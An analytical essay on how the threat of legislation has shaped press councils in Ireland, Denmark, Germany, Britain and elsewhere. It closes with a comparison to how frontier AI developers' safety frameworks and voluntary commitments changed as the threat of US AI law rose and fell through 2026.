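Ireland's Defamation Act 2009 lets the minister recognise one body as "the Press Council" if it meets certain conditions. It must have 13 members, of whom seven represent the public, five the publishers and one the journalists. Only its member publications may fund it. It must have a code of practice covering accuracy, harassment and privacy, and an ombudsman whose decisions either side can appeal to the council. The minister recognised the existing council in April 2010 and can withdraw recognition if it stops meeting the conditions.

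Horgan told the inquiry that the council itself had proposed most of the statute's provisions, though someone who read only the statute might think the state had imposed them. The industry accepted this law, which it had largely written, instead of another that it feared.

Publications are free to stay out of the council. Until 2026, the Act gave members an advantage in using a defence against defamation claims called "fair and reasonable publication". In judging whether an article met that standard, a court could consider whether the publication belonged to the council, kept to its code and obeyed its rulings. A publication outside the council could use the same defence if it proved that its own standards were just as high, which Horgan thought would be quite difficult. Horgan's *Preliminary statement for Leveson Inquiry* explains that the Act also gave legal privilege to the council's decisions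 and documents.

Danish law requires the traditional press to answer to the Danish Press Council. The Media Liability Act covers every publication that prints more than two issues a year and every holder of a broadcasting licence. The council can order an outlet to publish its ruling. An editor-in-chief who refuses may face a fine or prison, although the authorities rarely use this power. The council cannot fine an outlet for the original breach or award compensation to the person harmed.

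The Danish statute requires newspapers to take part, but online publications may choose whether to register. Those that do gain legal privileges such as the right to protect their sources, and many have joined for that reason.

By the definitions used here, both systems are co-regulation, though the Danish members regard theirs as self-regulation and half of the eight people on the Danish council are journalists or editorial managers. A Supreme Court judge has always chaired that council. The two statutes also achieve broad coverage differently. Denmark's law covers all print media. Ireland had nearly full coverage by 2012 without compulsion, with a membership that included every national newspaper, more than 90% of regional papers and about 60% of magazines, including most of the larger ones. No member had left or threatened to leave.

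The Irish defence probably does not explain all of this. No court had ruled on the council's part in it by 2012, and the defence never succeeded in a High Court trial, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The truth carriers*. It might still attract members if their lawyers think it could matter one day. Members may also have stayed because the government could revive its proposal, or because the council was useful to them. Newspaper lawyers had told Horgan that some of his decisions had saved their clients a lot of money.

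The legal reward for council membership has now largely gone. The Law Reform Commission's updated text of the *Defamation Act 2009* (2009) contains a new version of the defence, which took effect on March 1, 2026. A publisher must show that the article concerned a matter of public interest, that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, and that it published in good faith. The court considers what checks the publisher made, but no longer has to consider whether it belongs to the council. According to the Irish Statute Book's *Defence of fair publication on matter of public interest*, the new version covers only claims that arise after it took effect, so the old rule still applies to earlier ones.

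The council keeps its legal role under the Irish Statute Book's *Defamation (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026), which lists no change to the schedule that sets the conditions for recognition and adds a part on alternatives to going to court. Before a client sues a media company, their solicitor must now tell them about the council's complaints procedure and its cost. This may send the council more complaints, but it gives a newspaper less reason to join than a stronger defence in court would.

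Publishers, meanwhile, have more of the defamation reform they wanted. On its *Defamation* page, NewsBrands Ireland, the newspaper publishers' association, welcomed the 2026 Act as the end of a decade-long campaign and called the abolition of juries in defamation cases its centrepiece. Much of the 2007 trade no longer applies, because the statutory proposal was withdrawn long ago, the reforms have been enacted and the defence no longer rewards membership. If the council keeps its members over the next few years, reputation and habit will seem more likely explanations for its survival than they do now.

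### How the councils handled complaints

In its first four years, Ireland's ombudsman reached a decision on nearly 12% of the complaints it received. Britain's Press Complaints Commission, which the press then ran for the same purpose, did so for well under 1%. The two bodies received roughly similar numbers of complaints relative to population.

In 2011 the Irish ombudsman received 343 complaints and decided 42 of them. He upheld 17, rejected 15 and found in the other ten that the publication had already done enough to put things right. Another 19 ended in conciliation. Of the rest, complainants dropped 144 after a first enquiry, and the ombudsman dismissed only four for lack of any evidence of a breach.

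An Irish complainant was thus far more likely to get a ruling, but a higher rate of rulings does not necessarily mean better journalism. Ireland settled comparatively few cases by conciliation, so part of the gap may reflect different ways of resolving complaints. The Irish council could not open an investigation itself, so it could miss bad practice across a whole newspaper if no victim complained. Its main response to wider problems was to hold seminars, and its only penalty was an order to publish the ruling.

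Even that penalty's effect depends on where the ruling appears. Irish guidelines require a newspaper to print it promptly and unedited, on the same page as the original article or further forward, but if the article was on the front page, the ruling need only appear within the first four editorial pages. Horgan said editors took this very seriously, but Lord Justice Leveson replied that he had heard differing views.

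Danish editors have a stronger legal reason to publish rulings, and the threat of prison ensures that they do, but Fielden told the inquiry that their papers were still "burying" them on "sort of page 54". Members of the Danish parliament had criticised the placement of corrections and apologies. A detailed voluntary rule on placement may work better than a vague statutory one, provided newspapers follow it.

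In Germany, one newspaper's refusal to publish a ruling led to the suspension of the press council from 1982 to 1985. About 90% of publishers have since signed an undertaking to print the council's reprimands, but it still cannot dictate how prominently they appear. In 2007 *Bild*, the country's best-selling tabloid, responded to a ruling against it with an article criticising the decision. By the time of the Leveson Inquiry, the Bauer Media Group, a major magazine publisher, had let its undertaking lapse. The inquiry concluded that such disputes had damaged the council's public credibility.

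Germany and Ireland both founded press councils under threat of legislation, with very different results. The most likely reason is that the two governments differed in what they would accept instead of a law. Irish publishers knew that their government would reject any scheme that wasn't independent, and they gave the public a majority on the council. Germany's council had no public members and, for a long time, no written code. A threat may therefore produce only as much restraint as the people making it insist on, but two councils founded 50 years apart are weak evidence for a general rule.

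Sweden developed a fairly demanding system in a different way, with voluntary membership that had no statutory backing. Newspapers that broke the code had to pay towards the council's costs, and these payments made up about a fifth of its budget. The Leveson Inquiry attributed the high membership across the Nordic countries mostly to reputation and pride in good journalism. The Swedish procedure was slow, however. The ombudsman could take three or four months over a complaint, and the council another six or seven. In 2020 Sweden replaced the ombudsman and council with a media ombudsman and a media ethics board that also cover broadcasting.

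Ariev also warns that a code with no influence on journalists may hide the need for other action. Determining how often this has happened would require evidence that legislators dropped bills because of councils that did not work, which the record of complaints cannot provide.

### France and the countries without a council

Fielden studied only countries that have press councils, which limits what the finding can prove. Suppose that five out of six countries with councils had faced a proposed press law shortly before the founding, and that ten out of twelve countries without councils had faced similar proposals. The threat would then have been equally common in both groups (83%) and would not explain why only some countries founded councils. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have done the real count.

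France is the most useful case for comparison. It had no national press council until 2019, although its journalists had plenty of contact with countries that had one. It also has a strong privacy law. Article 9 of the Civil Code protects private life and allows judges to award damages or stop a publication. Invasion of privacy is also a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to €45,000.

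France may have lacked a press council because its publishers had little legislation left to prevent. Publishers elsewhere could promise that a council would improve the treatment of private lives if a privacy bill was withdrawn, but France already had a privacy law. Its courts did much of what a council would have done, though the public was less well informed as a result. French newspapers printed nothing about President François Mitterrand's second family until shortly before his death, partly because of the law and partly because French editors had traditionally been reluctant to report on private lives. Gossip magazines have since become more willing to take the legal risk.

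The French campaign for a press council supports this explanation up to a point. In December 2006, a group of journalists formed an association to create one. *Press Councils in Portugal and France* (Fidalgo, 2009) lists their reasons, which include a crisis of public trust and repeated ethical lapses but not a threatened law. They complained that politicians had taken no useful measures to protect citizens. By 2009 they wanted parliament to create the council by law, because they thought that only legislation would make publishers and journalists recognise it.

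The Leveson Inquiry thought the French attempt had probably failed for lack of industry support. Public distrust, which had also been growing in Ireland, was enough to mobilise some French journalists. But French publishers faced no proposal like the Irish one of 2003, so they could ignore the association without much risk.

Existing law cannot be the whole explanation. Irish newspapers were already subject to laws on defamation, contempt of court, data protection and incitement to hatred when they founded their council, and they still had reason to fear a new one. Ariev also reports considerable resistance in France to any regulation of the press beyond the general law, on the ground that even self-regulation can lead to censorship. People who hold that view may refuse to set up a council even under threat of legislation.

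Fidalgo noted in 2009 that Portugal, Greece, Italy and Spain, like France, had no national press council. Media scholars group these countries together because their newspapers have close ties to political parties, their journalists have weak professional organisations, and the state intervenes a good deal. If the threat of legislation were enough to produce a press council, these countries should have them, since an interventionist state should be good at making threats. Even under threat, an industry also needs publishers and journalists who can agree on a joint body.

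Portugal's first democratic press law created a well-regarded press council in 1975. Parliament funded it and elected some of its members. In 1990 politicians replaced it with a state authority that included three government appointees. The state regulator was already in place when publishers and the journalists' union began planning a voluntary council in late 2008. They disagreed about whether the council should cover broadcasting, and the union wanted the publishers to adopt their own ethical code first. Their joint working group had promised reports for February and May 2009 but had published neither by July.

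## British press regulation and threats that were not carried out

Portuguese politicians replaced a press council with a state authority. British politicians often threatened a similar change but never made it. Between 1947 and 1992 governments set up six inquiries that dealt with the press, and several ended with a warning that Parliament might have to legislate.

The Leveson Inquiry, which followed the phone-hacking scandal of 2011, found a recurring pattern in the history of British press regulation. Public anger led to an inquiry, the inquiry recommended a stronger voluntary body, and newspapers adopted the recommendations they objected to least. Behaviour sometimes improved for a while, until a new scandal started the process again. Moore and Ramsay (2012), in *A Free and Accountable Media*, had described much the same cycle in their evidence to the inquiry.

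Harker, Street and Cross (2016), in *'Moving in concentric circles'*, checked this account against Cabinet papers and found it too simple. Most of the early inquiries were mainly about newspaper closures and ownership. Ministers often appointed them to contain an argument and had no plan to legislate, so in some cases newspapers faced little real threat of legislation.

### Four inquiries, 1947–1977

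The first Royal Commission on the Press came about after the journalists' union and a group of MPs sought an investigation in 1946 into the power of a few newspaper owners. Herbert Morrison, the deputy prime minister, told the Cabinet that he did not expect it to lead to legislation. He hoped publicity would be enough to end bad practices. The commission reported in 1949, rejected state regulation, and proposed a voluntary General Council of the Press, with five of its 25 members from outside the industry.

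Publishers argued about the plan for more than three years. After C. J. Simmons, a Labour MP, introduced a bill for a statutory council in November 1952, the publishers quickly reached an agreement that satisfied the Conservative government, which then stopped the bill. The council that opened in 1953 had no outside members and no outside chair. It normally took complaints only from people affected by a story. Simmons warned that he or others would bring back a similar bill if the council failed.

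Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support, so this one was probably never very likely to become law. It still achieved in weeks what a Royal Commission had failed to in three years, although the government settled for much less than the commission had recommended.

A takeover battle and a run of newspaper closures led to the second Royal Commission in 1961. Its terms of reference did not cover press conduct, but its chairman, Lord Shawcross, criticised the council for ignoring the 1949 proposals. The commission recommended a time limit, after which the government should create a statutory body. The Leveson Inquiry gives this limit as two years. In 1963 the industry set up a new Press Council with a retired judge as chair and outsiders in a fifth of the seats.

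The next two inquiries led to fewer changes. In 1970 Harold Wilson's government organised the defeat of an MP's privacy bill and appointed a committee under Kenneth Younger instead. In 1972 the committee recommended that outsiders hold half the council's seats and that newspapers print critical rulings as prominently as the original story. The council gave outsiders ten of its 30 seats and ignored the recommendation on prominence. In 1977 a third Royal Commission, under the social scientist Oliver McGregor, made twelve recommendations and suggested that a statute might be necessary if the press did not respond, but ministers were more worried about the economy and failing newspapers. The council rejected five of the twelve recommendations outright, including a written code of conduct.

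Lord Brooke, who was responsible for press policy in the early 1990s, told the Leveson Inquiry that the later commissions achieved less because no MP had a bill "around to help". His explanation roughly fits, but in 1963 the pressure came from a recommended deadline. The government had already defeated the privacy bill by the time the council had to respond to Younger. A definite proposal or deadline seems to have achieved more than a general warning, but there are only four cases.

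### The last chance saloon

Tabloid newspapers became much more intrusive in the 1980s. In 1989 two more private members' bills, one on privacy and one on the right to reply to inaccurate stories, won enough support to worry the government, which appointed a committee under David Calcutt, a barrister. David Mellor, a Home Office minister, said on television that the press was drinking in the "last chance saloon".

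Calcutt's committee reported in June 1990. It recommended replacing the Press Council with a Press Complaints Commission (PCC), which would have 18 months to prove that voluntary regulation could work. Earlier inquiries had only mentioned legislation as a possibility, but this one described in detail the alternative, a statutory tribunal that could award compensation and stop publication. The home secretary, David Waddington, told MPs that this was "positively the last chance" for the industry (quoted in Puppis, Broughton Micova and Tambini, 2012, *Reforming the PCC*).

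The threat now had a specific proposal, a deadline and a minister's support, and the industry responded quickly, opening the PCC in January 1991. But publishers changed the design in their own favour. Calcutt's committee had wanted the PCC to write its own code and an independent panel to appoint its members. Instead, editors wrote the code, and the PCC's chairman, McGregor, who had led the third Royal Commission, appointed the members.

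In July 1992, after a series of stories about the marriage of the Prince and Princess of Wales, Mellor asked Calcutt to review the results. In his second report, in January 1993, Calcutt concluded that the PCC was not an effective regulator and that the newspapers, which had set it up and paid for it, dominated it. He recommended that Parliament create the tribunal.

By then the government was much weaker. It had a tiny majority, the country was in recession, and Mellor had resigned after newspaper stories about his private life. Even some leading critics of the press opposed the tribunal, including Clive Soley, an MP who had his own bill for a statutory regulator. Bingham (2012) thinks Calcutt's proposals failed partly because opponents could easily portray them as draconian. Newspapers would have more to fear from a harsher law, but Parliament may also be less likely to pass it.

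The industry kept making concessions while ministers hesitated. It gave the PCC a majority of outside members, more money and a telephone hotline for people being harassed by reporters, and it restricted bugging. Ministers meanwhile considered narrower measures, and by early 1994 their draft included a right to sue for invasion of privacy and new criminal offences. In March the prime minister, John Major, told the ministers responsible to start again. He later explained to the Leveson Inquiry that he had feared the newspapers' hostility would spread to other areas of policy.

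The industry then chose Lord Wakeham as the PCC's next chairman. He was a former Conservative minister who had led the Cabinet committee that weakened the draft. Major said the appointment persuaded Conservative MPs to wait and see how Wakeham got on. In July 1995 the government ruled out the tribunal, the right to sue and the new offences.

Stephen Dorrell, the minister who prepared that decision, had a tactical reason for not creating the right to sue. Creating it would leave the government with only the threat of statutory regulation, which nobody believed any more. This is a difficulty with using a law as a threat, since the government loses the threat once it passes the law.

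Harker and colleagues argue that ministers were not merely dithering during these five years, because they won improvements by holding legislation in reserve. They also think the final retreat probably did more harm than good, since it showed that the government was unable to act. Major himself called the PCC's changes "relatively trivial". No earlier government had obtained an outside majority, but the industry still paid for the PCC, wrote its code and could leave it.

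### From Diana's death to phone hacking

After Diana, Princess of Wales, died in August 1997, intense public anger led editors to tighten their rules on harassment and on stories about children, without an inquiry or a bill. Chris Smith, then culture secretary, told the Leveson Inquiry that Wakeham had asked him to keep pushing from outside because this would help with editors and owners. Smith also wanted stronger penalties and a PCC that opened its own investigations, but got neither. He thought newspapers behaved better for two or three years and then slipped back.

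This episode supports the view that public opinion can restrain newspapers without much help from a legislative threat. It also suggests that this restraint fades just as quickly.

The PCC was poorly equipped to discover that journalists at the *News of the World*, a Sunday tabloid, had been illegally listening to people's voicemail messages. The PCC could not demand documents, and it never used its power to hold oral hearings, according to the Leveson Inquiry's *Self-Regulation of the Press*. It also depended on publishers choosing to stay. The *Daily Mirror* and the *Financial Times* had threatened to leave after rulings against them, and the owner of the *Express* and *Star* titles did leave in January 2011. Sir Christopher Meyer, the chairman from 2003 to 2009, suggested to the inquiry that his tenure had been a success because he had warded off statutory regulation.

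In July 2011 the public learned that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The paper closed within days, and the prime minister, David Cameron, set up an inquiry under Lord Justice Leveson. In March 2012 the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) announced that it would close.

### Why the threat of a press law sounds hollow

Leveson published his report on November 29, 2012. Five days later the media scholar Damian Tambini (2012), in *Credible Threats*, an essay for the LSE Media Policy Project, offered an explanation for the cycle. His argument runs as follows:

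1. Self-regulation works well if an industry has a shared interest in consumers' trust, or if it needs to avoid statutory regulation. It needs at least one of these.
2. Newspapers lack the first, because they have too much to gain from breaking the rules.
3. They lack the second, because concern for press freedom stops the threat of a press law from being credible.
4. Press self-regulation is therefore likely to fail, and standards will slip, especially while online competition is hurting the industry.

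Tambini bases the first premise on several years of research into media self-regulation. He uses travel agents and advertisers to illustrate shared trust, since one dishonest firm can put customers off the whole trade. His examples of the need to avoid statute, which are banking, medicine and law, are weaker. The Leveson Inquiry's *Techniques of Regulation* observes that the bodies overseeing British doctors and solicitors get their powers from legislation, so they are better evidence for the effect of a law than for the effect of a threat to pass one. The same chapter has better evidence for the premise, a finding by Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, that most self-regulatory schemes began at least partly in response to a perceived threat of state intervention.

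The second premise rests on readers' curiosity, since, as Tambini puts it, "Privacy breach sells papers." Leveson explains that the market doesn't correct this because the people harmed by an intrusive story are usually not the people who buy the newspaper, whereas customers harmed by a travel agent can go elsewhere. The premise is too strong for newspapers that sell themselves on reliability, and in the Nordic countries reputation seems to keep most publishers in their press councils. It fits Britain's competitive tabloids much better, though even there the public's reaction to the Dowler story was enough to close a profitable title.

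The third premise is the most original and needs the most correction. Tambini writes that the threat of a press law "always sounds hollow", because opponents can denounce even a small amount of statute as an attack on a free press. But publishers made concessions in 1953, 1963 and the early 1990s, so they must have taken some threats seriously. More accurately, they believed the threat long enough to set up or reform a body, and stopped believing it before that body had to do anything that would burden them much. With this change, the argument still explains why the new press bodies disappointed people, and it also explains why Britain kept getting them.

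Cameron was meeting editors that day, and Tambini noted the irony that a prime minister who prefers self-regulation may have to threaten something worse to make it work.

### Leveson's incentives and their repeal

Leveson tried to make the system depend less on threats. He wanted the industry to set up a new regulator with a board independent of serving editors and of government. A statute would provide for a separate body to check the regulator against published criteria, first when it applied for recognition and then at regular intervals. The statute would not regulate newspapers itself. Publishers who joined would gain advantages in court, as Irish publishers already did. The checks would take place even when there was no scandal, and the courts could apply the incentives without a minister having to confront the press each time.

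Cameron welcomed the central findings but had concerns about using a statute, as 5RB's *Recommends an independent regulator underpinned by statute* recorded at the time. The main parties settled on a Royal Charter, which is a formal grant by the monarch on ministers' advice. The Charter took effect in 2013 and provided for a Press Recognition Panel to check press regulators. Parliament put the incentives in an ordinary law, the Crime and Courts Act 2013.

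Section 40 of that Act concerned legal costs. English courts normally order the loser to pay most of the winner's costs. Under section 40, a newspaper that belonged to a recognised regulator would generally not have to pay the other side's costs, while one that did not belong could have to pay both sides' costs even if it won. Suppose a celebrity sues a newspaper, each side spends £100,000, and the newspaper wins. Normally the newspaper would recover most of its £100,000, but under section 40 it could have to pay the full £200,000 if it did not belong to a recognised regulator. The court could make an exception if the result would be unjust.

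The rule could take effect only if a recognised regulator existed and a minister brought the section into force. Most large publishers joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in 2014 and refused to seek recognition. A smaller regulator, IMPRESS, applied, and the panel recognised it in October 2016. No mainstream national newspaper belonged to IMPRESS, but after its recognition the main remaining obstacle was the minister's decision.

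By April 2016 the culture secretary, John Whittingdale, had said he was "not minded" to bring section 40 into force. Many newspapers campaigned against it in early 2017, and the Conservative manifesto that year promised to repeal it, according to MediaWrites. In March 2018 Matt Hancock, who had become culture secretary that January, confirmed that the government would repeal section 40. He also cancelled the second part of the Leveson Inquiry, which was to examine unlawful conduct at newspapers once the criminal trials were over. According to the Law Gazette, he cited "seismic changes" in the media since 2011.

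The repeal came in the *Media Act 2024*, which Parliament passed on its last day before the general election, and took effect on July 24, 2024. Press Gazette's *Media Bill passed* reports that some peers objected, with one complaint of a "wicked" deal with newspaper owners. Courts can still award extra damages against a publisher outside the recognised system, but only for outrageous conduct, so most publishers have little legal reason to join. In March 2026, Ireland removed its own, milder reward for membership.

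Section 40 was in one way the strongest threat in this history, because Parliament had already passed it, but it failed to bring the large publishers into the recognised system. No minister used it, so we cannot tell whether the publishers stayed out because they expected that or because they objected to recognition so strongly that they would have paid rather than join.

### Press freedom, IPSO and the ordinary law

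Many opponents of section 40 think the threat to newspapers ought to be weak. Newspapers investigate the politicians who would write a press law, so a government that can credibly threaten newspapers may also be able to influence what they print. The *Media Bill supporting documents* gave a possible chilling effect on press freedom as the reason for repeal. The News Media Association's *Media Bill* (2024), a briefing for publishers of about 900 titles, also called for repeal. Guy Black, a Conservative peer and newspaper executive, told the House of Lords that the section held "a gun to the head" of the press for the first time since 1695, when press licensing ended in England.

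This objection is strongest against Calcutt's tribunal, which could have stopped publication. It is weaker against a body that only checks whether a regulator is independent. Puppis and colleagues found that several European press councils have "state involvement without state capture". Someone who fully accepts the objection still has reason to agree with Tambini that a press law makes a poor threat, but considers weaker self-regulation an acceptable result.

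Supporters of IPSO reply that it is better than the PCC. Its members sign contracts, so its powers are legally enforceable. It can fine a publisher up to £1 million, and by 2016 it had gained the power to open investigations itself and was testing an arbitration scheme. Harker and colleagues concluded that year that IPSO improved on earlier regulation, although an industry body still controlled its funding. They thought the government's best tactic was to leave IPSO alone and keep the threat of intervention in the background. The government did leave IPSO alone, but it withdrew the threat two years later.

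IPSO's main members did not leave after that, so it can evidently survive without section 40. But membership may not burden them much, since IPSO did not fine any publisher in its first ten years.

A third reply is that ordinary law was the main check on the press. Phone hacking was already a crime, and journalists went to prison for it. Judges also used the Human Rights Act 1998 to develop a right to sue for misuse of private information, which gave people much of the protection that publishers had persuaded ministers to abandon in 1995. In January 2025 the publisher of *The Sun* apologised to Prince Harry and paid him substantial damages for intrusion between 1996 and 2011.

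Those dates also show the weakness of relying on the courts. The courts seem to have punished the worst conduct more effectively than any press council did, but often many years later. Leveson also pointed out that a law does little to deter people who expect to escape detection, or whose victims cannot afford to sue. A complaints body is supposed to be quicker and cheaper, and to deal with inaccurate or cruel stories that break no law.

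### A missing threat or a badly designed body

The historian Tom O'Malley argues that British self-regulation failed mainly because owners funded and controlled it and did not want to enforce standards. The PCC's record supports this. A body that cannot demand documents, and that members can leave after a critical ruling, would struggle no matter how much its members feared Parliament. Better design might also have made up for a weak threat, since an independent regulator with secure funding can keep working after politicians lose interest.

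But good designs were available throughout. The 1949 commission proposed outside members, and Calcutt proposed independent appointments. Publishers dropped these features because ministers let them, and O'Malley himself says politicians avoided statutory reform for fear of provoking the industry. The bad design therefore resulted largely from the weak threat.

Publishers founded the councils of 1953 and 1991 under threat of legislation, but the government lacked the will to hold out for the recommended body and then to keep checking on it once the scandal had passed. Leveson's plan dealt with both problems on paper. However, it left a minister to decide whether to start the costs rule, and that minister had as much reason to fear the newspapers as Major had in 1994.

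## Whether AI developers' conduct has followed the threat of law

British newspapers made concessions when ministers had a definite proposal and resisted when the government lost interest. If frontier developers behave the same way, they should make most of their promises when legislation looks likely and scale them back when it does not.

The evidence can be misleading. A framework takes months to write, so it may appear long after the threat that prompted it. A company can change what it does without changing what it promises, or the other way round. It may also drop a promise for a good reason, such as finding that a test does not work.

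### The threat of US law since 2023

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. More hearings followed that summer. On October 30, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report their largest training runs to the government. A later president could revoke the order, but companies had to take it seriously because it relied on powers that Congress had already granted.

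Congress passed no AI safety law, and in 2024 the main threat of law came from California. In August its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In May the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate removed the ban, 99 to 1. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had campaigned against it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his objection that the ban would have blocked state regulation without any federal law to replace it. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

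For most of 2025, the threat of law was weak in Washington but growing in the states. California enacted a milder law, Senate Bill 53, in September, and the federal government would have had little reason to block state laws if nobody expected states to pass them.

In June 2026 the federal government changed course. A new executive order set up a "voluntary framework" for the government to see the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing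 System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

After that, no developer could doubt that the government had the power to stop a release. But companies had little idea how much restraint would satisfy it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and will take control in January 2027. Many people in Washington and San Francisco had also begun to favour "pacing" AI, or deliberately controlling how fast it advances. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, called this a fragile consensus and complained that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. By late 2026 the government had the power to act and more politicians wanted it to, but they had not agreed on a specific proposal.

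The table sets this history beside what developers did.

| Period | Threat of US law | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| May–December 2023 | Rising, with Senate hearings and Biden's order | 15 companies made commitments to the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks |
| January–September 2024 | Weak in Congress, strong in California until the veto | 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments, and Google DeepMind published its first framework |
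| October 2024–April 2025 | Falling, after the veto and the revocation of Biden's order | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others published their first frameworks, while Anthropic and OpenAI revised theirs |
| May–December 2025 | Weak in Washington, rising in the states | xAI and Google DeepMind weakened some of their commitments |
| January–May 2026 | Still weak in Washington, with California's law in force | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause |
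| June–December 2026 | Rising, with the forced withdrawal and the change of Congress | Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company and delayed a training run |

The first row and the last two fit the prediction fairly well. But ChatGPT alarmed both legislators and developers in 2023, so developers might have written frameworks that year even if no senator had held a hearing. The third row is a problem for the threat account, since companies published many new frameworks just as the threat of federal law was fading.

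### Whether companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16 companies that had signed the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Two of them independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had met the criterion.

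The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who obtained them could run a copy of the model. Wang and colleagues report that eleven companies met none of the three criteria for protecting weights and that no company met all three. The average score therefore cannot exceed 21%, which is consistent with the 17% given in their abstract but not the 22.9% given in their results.

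These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. A company has good reason to keep details of its security private, and several signatories mostly use other companies' models, so they have few weights of their own to protect. Still, the differences between commitments suggest that commercial interest mattered. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps to market them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

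The study ends three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order, so it covers the period when the federal threat was relatively strong. Even then, the average company could document only about half of what it had promised. The commitments included no system for checking whether companies kept them, so a company that did little was unlikely to be caught.

The difference between the two groups could support the threat account. The July signatories included the developers of the most capable models, and those companies had the most to lose from a law. But Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies' existing practices were closer to the commitments. If so, some of them had promised to do what they already did, and their high scores are weak evidence of restraint.

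Safety frameworks score lower still, though against a harder standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve frameworks with 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere's lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. (Anthropic's score is for the version it replaced in February 2026.)

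A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most developers could therefore promise much more just by matching what other companies had already promised. Nine of the twelve did not commit to looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept.

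The threat of US law does not explain the differences between companies very well. G42, which is based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 38% on governance, while Google DeepMind scored 12%, Meta 15% and xAI 16%. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious rules, because it is less likely to have to follow them soon.

### How the frameworks changed

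Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, with a log of the changes. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version, in which Anthropic said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures did not keep up with them.

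Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and gave the employee in charge of the policy more duties. It also replaced some fixed testing rules with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic could now wait up to six months, instead of three, between full assessments of a model it was still improving. It said the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often at the expense of testing well. The new version appeared 16 days after Newsom's veto, too soon for the veto to have prompted a full rewrite.

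The next two revisions came in 2025. In March Anthropic added a threshold for weapons development by state programmes, but withdrew a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below. On May 14 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its stronger security standard had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic argued that the main weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic made it just as the stricter rule was about to become a burden.

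In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call version 3.0, from February 2026, the most significant update so far. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. It said that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it also said this had not yet happened. In exchange, it added the Risk Reports and public roadmaps for improving safety. Anthropic describes the roadmap goals as public targets that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

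Critics saw this as a broken promise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now considered all such commitments by AI companies worthless.

OpenAI published a trial version of its framework in December 2023 and a full revision in April 2025. The revision added a separate report on whether a model's safeguards were good enough, but OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracked. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI also removed a passage promising a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable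 safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make it only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Google DeepMind's framework changed similarly between February and September 2025. Version 3.0 added a threshold for AI that could manipulate people on a large scale, but Stelling and colleagues found that several older commitments had become vaguer. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research, while version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function", and it let the company consider how much risk a model would add to the risk competitors' models already posed.

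Of the developers in the study, xAI most clearly loosened its language. In February 2025 it promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in August it wrote only that it "may" do so. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Anthropic explained its changes at length, but neither xAI nor Google DeepMind published a clear justification, so it is hard to tell whether they were backing away from their commitments or correcting them.

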